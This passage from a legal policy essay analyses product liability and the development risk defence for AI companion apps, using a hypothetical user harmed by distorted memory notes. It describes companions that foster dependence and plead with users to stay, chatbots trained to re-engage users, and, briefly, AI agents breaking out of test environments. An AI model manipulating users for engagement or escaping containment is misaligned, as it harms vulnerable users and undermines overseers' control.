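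The company would reply that Krook wrote about conversations, not stored notes, and that nobody who read him would have thought to check whether an app forgets good news faster than bad. It could also argue that if a general warning about low mood is enough to defeat the defense, no companion maker could ever use it, although lawmakers chose to keep it for software.

Both sides have a point, and a court could resolve the dispute by asking what a competent researcher would have done with the warning. A researcher who took Krook seriously would have simulated a user for several hundred conversations and checked whether the companion's tone became darker. That test would have revealed the fault even if no one had suspected the notes. Knowing the type of harm should defeat the defense if it would have led a competent researcher to run such a test, but not if it would only have caused general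 unease.

Jana's second argument is that the company expected surprises. Suppose its 2027 risk assessment acknowledges that the model may behave unpredictably in long relationships. In *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (*European Journal of Risk Regulation*, March 2025), Izquierdo Grau argues that unpredictability is a risk implicit in every AI product and therefore cannot count as an unknown one. He gives the example of a self-driving car, which bases its decisions on data from its own journeys and those of the rest of the fleet, and thinks this leaves little room for real surprises. He concludes that the defense will be extremely difficult to use for AI and will remain relevant mainly to medicines and food.

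*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) similarly argues that legal citations invented by AI tools are a foreseeable engineering risk if they can follow in a calculable way from the model's architecture and the text it receives.

Izquierdo Grau combines the idea that an AI system's behavior is predictable from its data with the idea that makers must accept all unpredictability as their own risk. Under the first idea, a court still has to examine the evidence on whether a particular fault was discoverable, but the second makes that evidence irrelevant and removes the defense for AI. He also concludes that a manufacturer cannot use the defense while it controls the product. That is difficult to reconcile with Article 11, which offers the defense for exactly that period. In a 2020 article he quotes, Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas instead expected the defense to play a key role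 for vehicles with learning algorithms, despite its very high requirements.

The car is also an imperfect comparison. A crash is obvious and appears in the fleet's data, while a user who becomes depressed may write shorter messages or stop writing. A general statement that the model may behave unexpectedly should not defeat the defense, just as general awareness of side effects does not defeat it for medicines. A risk assessment that said the notes might become distorted over time would be different, because the company would then have known where to look.

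Jana's strongest argument is based on the company's own records. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares an AI system's logs and risk assessments to the internal safety reports that American courts have long accepted as evidence of what a company knew or could have foreseen. Suppose the company gave the new model to 100,000 users in June 2027 and kept another 100,000 on the old one for six months. If 3,000 people in the first group and 2,500 in the second showed signs of depression in their messages, the difference would be 500, and chance alone would rarely produce one of more than about 150. The company could therefore have detected the harm by December 2027, four months before Jana's first symptoms, even without knowing what caused it.

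This calculation depends on the company's size. With 1,000 users in each group, the figures would be 30 and 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small company could truthfully say that its records revealed nothing, and it would have no access to a larger rival's records. It could also point out that European privacy law restricts searching messages for signs of illness, although counting such signs without identifying anyone is less intrusive.

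The company might argue that its private files do not count as accessible knowledge, a question Burton left open in the hepatitis C case. But the files can also help a careful maker. If it compared the two groups and found no difference, it would have strong evidence that the fault was undiscoverable. Without having looked, it could show the court little more than that it did not know about the fault.

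The memory fault was probably discoverable when the company installed the model in June 2027, because the company could have simulated several hundred conversations and read the resulting notes. If so, the defense should fail.

The company would have a better case if the fault developed only with real people, whose sad reactions to the companion's replies made the notes worse. If the company's own records count as accessible knowledge, the fault was still discoverable by November 2027, and the defense should fail for an illness that began in April 2028. If they do not count, the fault became discoverable in May 2028, when the researchers published their findings. The company could then have a defense for the illness Jana had already developed, but probably not for any later deterioration. A court would have to separate the earlier harm from the later harm, as the New Jersey judges did with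 the damage to Carol Ann Feldman's teeth.

All of this assumes that the state of knowledge counts for as long as the company controls the product. If the company could rely on the state of knowledge in January 2027 instead, it would win on the memory fault, which did not exist then, but still lose on the crisis response and dependence.

### If the app was already on the market

Now suppose the company had launched the app in March 2024, with all other dates unchanged. Jana signed up in February 2027, after the revised directive took effect, so she has a good argument that the new rules apply. A chair that reaches the market in 2027 falls under the new rules even if the manufacturer has sold the same design since 2024, because each physical item is treated separately. A new account is arguably like a new chair. The company would answer that there is only one app, which runs on its servers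 and reached the market in 2024. The directive does not settle the point, but Jana's reading seems better, because otherwise a company could keep an old app under the 1985 rules for decades while signing up new users.

A user who signed up in November 2026 needs a different argument, because the account already existed when the rules changed. That argument depends on whether the June 2027 update was a substantial modification, which would make the app a new product. Broadly, the update must have changed the app in a way the company's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also altered or increased the danger. Recital 39 is more favorable to claimants because it treats a change in the risk profile as enough, but a recital cannot override an article.

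An update that only makes the model write faster or make fewer mistakes would probably not be substantial. Adding memory notes is more likely to qualify, because it created a new hazard, that the app could distort those notes. The company might argue that it anticipated better models in its 2024 assessment. But if such a general expectation were enough, almost no update would be substantial, because every software company expects to improve its product.

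Before the directive was adopted, industry groups pressed for protection from this kind of argument. *Product Liability Directive*, an article on the technology policy blog Project DISCO, called for a rule that updates not restart the liability period. The final text includes this protection for minor updates but not for substantial ones.

If the update was not substantial, the 1985 directive still governs the November 2026 user's claim. The user would first have to establish that software was a product under the old rules. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), a law firm briefing, describes that point as controversial. The user would also not have the new directive's rights to evidence or its presumptions. The development risk defense would still fail for the crisis response and dependence, because both dangers could have been discovered before the 2024 launch.

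The company would not need the defense for the memory fault. Under the 1985 rules, a producer is not liable for a defect that probably arose after it put the product into circulation, and this one arose with the update. The user would have to sue for negligence instead. The defense might be stronger for an older app. The maker of an app launched in 2017 could plausibly argue that dependence was undiscoverable at the time, although the right to compensation for anything it supplied that year expires in 2027.

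### The same facts in an American state

If Jana lived in an American state that followed the *Restatement (Third)*, she would have to prove much of what the directive requires the company to disprove. According to the European Law Institute, most states still rely on the older section 402A. Many of them nevertheless require a claimant to show that the danger was knowable.

Jana would start with some disadvantages under American law. Knox and colleagues note that it is unclear which branch of tort law governs AI companions, and that people with purely emotional harm have fewer remedies. Knox and colleagues count depression caused by isolation as purely emotional harm, whereas the European directive expressly covers recognized psychological illness. Jana's diagnosis and lost sleep would help, but the result would depend on the state.

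To prove a defective design, she would usually have to propose a safer alternative that is also practical and affordable, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains. An automatic referral to a crisis line would meet this test, and so would a polite goodbye. For the memory fault, she could propose notes that keep good and bad news in proportion, or no notes.

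She would also have to prove that the risk was foreseeable. This would be easy for the crisis response, because New York and California had already passed laws on it. She could probably prove it for dependence too, using the Replika study and later experiments, although the company would again stress the lack of evidence that dependence causes illness. The main dispute would be over the memory fault. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, suggests that negligence may be difficult to prove because an agent can cause harm in ways that are hard to predict.

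In reply, Jana would rely on the analyst's November 2027 report. *Operational Agency* argues that a developer that ignores its own logs is in a weaker position than the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper*, because it already has the kind of warning they had no way to receive. From November 2027 the company knew about the problem and kept supplying the app, so it should have warned users or changed the model. For the earlier months, she would need an expert to show that reasonable testing in June 2027 would have revealed the fault.

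The burden of proof could decide the case if the experts disagree and neither side can establish whether a simulation would have revealed the memory fault before release. In Germany the company would lose the defense, because it has to prove that the fault was undiscoverable. In the American state, Jana would lose her claim for any harm before November 2027, because she has to prove that it was foreseeable. Her first symptoms appeared in April 2028, so she could still win if she persuaded the jury that a warning in November would have prevented them.

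Juries may be receptive to this kind of claim. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn, and concluded that this was a substantial factor in a young user's harm. But researchers had been studying social media's effects on young people for years. The makers of a new kind of companion memory could more plausibly say that they had no warning of the harm it might cause.

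## Proposals to keep, narrow or remove the defense

Under the revised directive, a companion maker would probably lose the development risk defense for dangers that researchers had already described, but might keep it for a new fault like the one in Jana's memory notes. The dispute over reform therefore concerns a fairly small group of injuries, those caused by faults that nobody had good reason to look for. Companies say they most need protection in these cases, because their products are new.

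### The "early days" argument

The only way to discover how two years of nightly conversation with an AI companion affects lonely people is to let some of them have those conversations. OpenAI made a general version of this argument in its April 2023 post *Our approach to AI safety*. The company said that it could not predict every way people would use or abuse its technology, and that "learning from real-world use is a critical component" of making it safer. If companies must pay for dangers that only use can reveal, they may release products later or not at all, and the dangers will stay unknown for longer.

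Supporters also point to the people whom companions help, such as the 30 Replika users in the Stanford survey who said the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. A company that withdraws an app to avoid lawsuits takes it away from these people too, and they cannot sue for the loss. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had a similar concern in October 2025, when he vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harm, such as encouraging self-harm. He wrote that the restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, since the maker of a language model can rarely promise that it will never produce a particular kind of reply.

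The third part of the argument is that removing the defense would hurt small companies more than large ones. Suppose a company has to spend 2 million euros a year on trials, insurance and lawyers before it can safely accept liability for unknown dangers. That is 10 cents per user for a company with 20 million users and 100 euros per user for a company with 20,000. The smaller company may close or sell itself to the larger one. The law firm Freshfields warned the Law Commission in late 2025 that "overly dramatic, pro-claimant reforms" would burden businesses and make Britain less attractive for investment (*New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project*). There is little evidence for such warnings. The 2004 study for the European Commission found no country or industry in which the absence of the defense had clearly held back innovation.

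### What critics reply

A new product can have a danger that was already known. Character.AI launched 46 years after Weizenbaum published his account of people's emotional involvement with ELIZA. According to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, said in January 2026 that true legal novelty is rare and that many AI harms involve new facts but settled principles. That view concerns the law, so it does not show that anyone could have discovered a particular fault.

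The argument about learning from use also works against companies that do not try to learn. A company that relies on early use to find dangers needs good records and staff who study them, and with both it should learn of the dangers before long.

Early users are also, in effect, taking part in a trial. In a clinical trial, participants give consent, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and European law requires member states to have a system for compensating anyone the trial injures. Early users of AI companions have none of these protections, and the defense can deny them compensation for the injuries that early use reveals. Companies can reply that people choose these apps knowing that they are new, and that no software company could operate under the rules for drug trials. But critics do not need to demand consent forms to argue that, if everyone benefits from what early users reveal,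 the injured ones should not bear the losses alone.

Companies sometimes say that they are best placed to identify the risks of their own products. *It's Time for Accountability*, published on 30 November 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, responds that companies have strong incentives to keep people talking. It cites leaked documents about Meta training chatbots to message users first to improve "re-engagement and user retention". If companies are nevertheless best placed to identify the risks, that is a reason to make them liable. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), British MPs and peers complained that AI developers can pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. They wanted responsibility to sit with those best able to prevent harm. They were mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy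 and redress, but the same reasoning could apply to AI companions, because an ordinary user is even less able than a business to find a hidden fault.

The concern about small companies is harder to answer, and the defense is only part of the problem. Much depends on how the law divides liability between an app's maker and the company that supplies its language model. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care in negligence for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, though a company that has already sent out safety updates may be more likely to owe one. This leaves small app makers with most of the risk and gives their suppliers little reason to test how a model behaves as a companion. The revised directive is better on this point because the user can claim the whole loss from either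 company.

Exempting small companies would also give the least protection to their users, who may need it most. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge.

### The main options

The table applies six options to the hardest version of Jana's case, in which the memory fault developed only with real users. An analyst at the company noticed something odd in November 2027, Jana fell ill in April 2028, and researchers published their findings about the fault in May.

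| Option | Who bears the loss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the defense and count accessible knowledge up to the injury | Jana, unless the company's own records count as accessible | Disputes between experts about dates |
| Require the user to prove that the risk was foreseeable | Jana, unless she obtains the analyst's report and shows that a warning would have helped | Users depend on the company's files |
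| Deny the defense where surprises were predictable | The company | Close to abolishing the defense for AI |
| Make the defense depend on testing and reporting | The company | Someone must define adequate testing |
| Remove the defense for companions | The company | Companies pay for faults that no test could reveal |
| Compensate users from an industry fund | All companies that pay into the fund | The fund must decide whose illness a chatbot caused |

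### Keeping the defense but updating it

The Law Commission opened a consultation on product liability on 8 October 2026. Its provisional proposals would keep the existing defenses, with updates so that they "continue to work effectively in cases concerning digital products". In 1977, by contrast, the Commission recommended strict liability without a development risk defense. It says its current proposals seek an appropriate balance between consumers and businesses, and give businesses the certainty they need to manage their liability.

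How the defense is updated matters more than the decision to keep it. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the defense depends on the state of knowledge when the producer supplied the product. According to Freshfields, the review's terms of reference asked whether the defense should change for technologies that companies can update repeatedly. For products that a company can still change, Parliament could extend the relevant period to the time of the user's injury. That would avoid the uncertainty over the word "or" in the European directive. Parliament could also delete the reference to "a producer of products of the same description", which led to the European litigation of the 1990s.

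Other proposals would probably help companion users more. The Law Commission would treat software and AI systems as products, however the company delivers them, along with the design features of social media and other online platforms. The present Act fits apps poorly because it defines products as goods or electricity. Claimants who face exceptional difficulties of proof would benefit from a rebuttable presumption of defect and a mechanism for sharing risk. For example, a court could award 40% of the damages if there is a 40% chance that the app caused the illness, when the ordinary rule would award nothing. In *Barker v Corus*, a 2006 asbestos case, English judges similarly made each employer pay in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma within months, so that victims could recover in full from any one employer.

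The Law Commission also proposes a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm. The 1987 Act already covers any impairment of a person's mental condition, but English negligence law strictly limits psychiatric claims, especially by relatives. In *Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), the Supreme Court held that relatives who become ill after a death can generally claim only if they witnessed an accident or its immediate aftermath. A parent who falls ill after their child talks privately with a chatbot for months and then dies by suicide would struggle to meet that test. The framework will need to specify whether such a parent can claim, and how severe a user's own distress must be.

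Under the proposals, a substantial modification by the producer would restart the period after which claims expire, and that period would rise to 25 years for harm that stays hidden. Responses are due by 14 January 2027. The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government would then have to decide whether to legislate, so users in England and Wales will depend on existing law for some time. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce concluded in July that existing law is largely adequate. The Law Commission is less confident, noting that claimants under the 1987 Act may face significant hurdles in proving defect and causation.

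Claimants' groups disagree with industry about more than the defense. In 2020, the European consumer organization BEUC asked for the defense to be abolished. APIL, a British association of personal injury lawyers, warned during an earlier consultation that rules different from the European Union's would burden both businesses and consumers. It also wanted group actions that include every affected consumer who does not opt out. *Empowering people to hold tech accountable*, by the British think tank IPPR, similarly calls for removing barriers to suing technology companies. For users whose claims are worth a few thousand pounds, an affordable way to sue may matter more than the wording of the defense.

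### Relying on foreseeability instead

American reformers have mostly tried to bring chatbots within ordinary product liability. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero proposed this for companions in March 2025 in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*. She argues that a companion may have a defective design if its maker built it to maximize engagement, encourage dependence and facilitate addiction, and that companies whose companions are known to harm vulnerable users should at least warn them. Courts could then develop standards case by case while people continued to enjoy the benefits of companions.

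Neither theory requires a court to hold a company liable for dangers that nobody could have discovered. A company that deliberately encourages dependence can hardly claim the risk was unknowable, and the duty to warn covers harms people already know about. The memory fault in Jana's case is different because nobody designed it or knew about it. Gordon-Tapiero's theories would therefore help Jana more with the companion's pleas to stay than with the faulty notes.

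Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University thinks the usual tests for defects do not suit AI. According to the abstract of her article, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), AI products show "behavior", while traditional products have static conditions. The law has standards of behavior for people and companies but not for products. She also notes that one American state classified an online gambling app as a product and another did not.

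The AI LEAD Act would remove that second difficulty for AI. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people and attorneys general sue developers in federal court. Its definition of harm includes mental anguish and emotional distress, which makes it broader than the European directive, which requires psychological damage to be medically recognized.

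The bill is, however, more cautious than European law on unknown risks. Its design rule resembles the *Restatement (Third)* and depends on whether a reasonable alternative could have reduced the foreseeable risks. Its warning rule also depends on foreseeability. A developer would not need a development risk defense against these claims, because a user who could not show that the danger was foreseeable would lose anyway. The bill also allows claims over products in an unreasonably dangerous condition, under a rule similar to the older section 402A. Federal judges might then have to resolve the disagreement between *Beshada* and *Anderson* again.

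Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, introduced the GUARD Act the following month. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. A ban avoids the question of what a company could have known, but it also takes companions away from teenagers who benefit from them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require chatbot companies to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, evaluate their products' safety and publish the results. It notes that no federal law specifically requires companies to test for such harm, although 86% of American children aged 9 to 17 use or interact with AI. The duty to prevent harm would strengthen protection against known dangers, such as replies that encourage suicide. But it is a negligence standard, so a child injured by an undiscoverable fault would receive no compensation.

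### Denying the defense for predictable surprises

In 2019, the European Commission's experts proposed denying the defense when it was predictable that a product might develop in unforeseen ways. Under this rule, courts in AI companion cases would not have to decide whether a competent researcher would have simulated several hundred conversations to discover the risk.

Lawmakers could avoid abolishing the defense altogether by applying the rule only to products whose behavior can change without a deliberate decision by the maker. The rule would then cover Jana's app, which rewrites its own notes, but not a drug. It might also cover a navigation app that learns its user's favorite routes, though that app is much less likely to make anyone ill.

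The rule should depend on the kind of product. Making it depend on whether the company had acknowledged in writing that its product was unpredictable would be worse, because a company would lose the defense by writing a candid risk assessment and could keep it by writing nothing.

### Making the defense depend on testing and reports

Lawmakers could instead let a company use the defense only if it had simulated long conversations before release, monitored its users afterwards and promptly reported signs of harm. This would address the main economic objection to the defense, that a company can spend less by remaining ignorant of risks than by researching them.

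The reporting condition would have to favor companies that report faults over those that stay silent. Suppose a user of Jana's app had fallen ill in October 2027, a month before the analyst noticed the problem. A company that published the analyst's finding in November would keep the defense for that user, because nobody knew about the fault in October, but lose it for people who fell ill after November, including Jana. A company that hid the finding should lose the defense for all of these users, since hiding it could otherwise preserve the defense for longer.

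Shared reports could also help small companies. A company with only 1,000 users on each version of its model could not have detected Jana's memory fault from its own figures. If 50 such companies used the same underlying model and pooled their figures, they might see signs of depression in 1,500 people on the new version and 1,250 on the old one. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 105, so a difference of 250 would be enough to detect the fault. But the companies would have to define signs of depression in the same way, and combining these records would require strong privacy safeguards.

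Some British politicians favor similar duties for other reasons. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed pre-release safety evidence and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the regulation of advanced AI. Its main concerns included recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments. The Joint Committee on Human Rights made 20 recommendations in September, which would also put due diligence duties on developers, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026). A companion maker could meet duties like these and still miss a psychological harm, unless the rules required it to look for one.

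Testing need not be expensive. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that in October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. If an outside group can find this weakness, so can the company. The option's main disadvantage is that it brings the maker's conduct back into strict liability. Courts would have to decide which tests were adequate, and a company that had run every required test might expect to escape liability even when an accessible study had revealed the danger. The conditions should therefore supplement the existing test of discoverability, never replace it.

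### Removing the defense for companions or minors

An EU member state could use Article 18 of the revised directive to remove the defense for companion apps. A case like Jana's would then not require anyone to establish what was discoverable in 2027. The defense should already fail for poor crisis responses and dependence, so removing it would add liability mainly for new kinds of fault. The extra payments might therefore be modest, although insurers have little experience on which to base premiums.

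The state would first have to define a companion. If the definition depended on marketing, a company could call its app a general assistant to escape the rule. If it depended on use, it would include ChatGPT and any other chatbot people confide in. A definition based on features might work better, such as one covering apps that remember personal conversations and present themselves as having feelings. Companies could avoid the stricter rule by removing those features, which might reduce users' dependence.

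An exclusion for minors faces a different obstacle, because Article 18 refers to categories of products, not of victims. A state would probably have to exclude the defense for apps aimed at children or readily accessible to them, which would also benefit adults using those apps. A company that checked ages effectively could keep the defense, so the rule would encourage such checks.

A country that excludes the defense could protect its residents even against a foreign company. Under European Union rules, the law of the injured person's home country usually governs a product claim if the company marketed the product there. But the company could withdraw from the country, especially if it is a small market. Luka withdrew from Italy in 2023 after an order from the Italian privacy authority.

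### Insurance and compensation funds

Removing the defense helps users only if the company they sue can pay damages. Lawmakers could require companion makers to carry insurance, as Germany did for drug companies in 1976. But Germany also capped the drug companies' liability, which made the risk easier to insure. The 1985 directive let member states cap total liability, but the revised directive does not, so a European government probably could not combine required insurance with a cap for companion makers without a change in European law.

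A fund could pay injured users without a lawsuit. The United States has run one for vaccines since 1988, following a surge in vaccine lawsuits. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents on each dose for every disease it prevents. The program presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if an official table lists the injury and it began within a certain time after vaccination.

Nobody could write such a table for companions yet. Suppose 10 million people use these apps, 250,000 of them become depressed each year for other reasons, and the apps cause another 500 cases. A levy of one euro per user would raise 10 million euros, enough to pay each of those 500 people 20,000 euros. But if the fund could not tell which cases the apps caused and paid everyone who became depressed, each person would receive about 40 euros.

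A narrower fund would avoid this problem by paying only when a company had successfully used the development risk defense. By then, the user would have proved the defect and its link to the illness, and the company would have proved that nobody could have discovered the defect. Such cases should be rare, so the levy could be small. Companies would keep the defense they say they need, and the injured person would still be compensated. However, users would still need the money and evidence to sue, and many would lose on causation before the defense became relevant.
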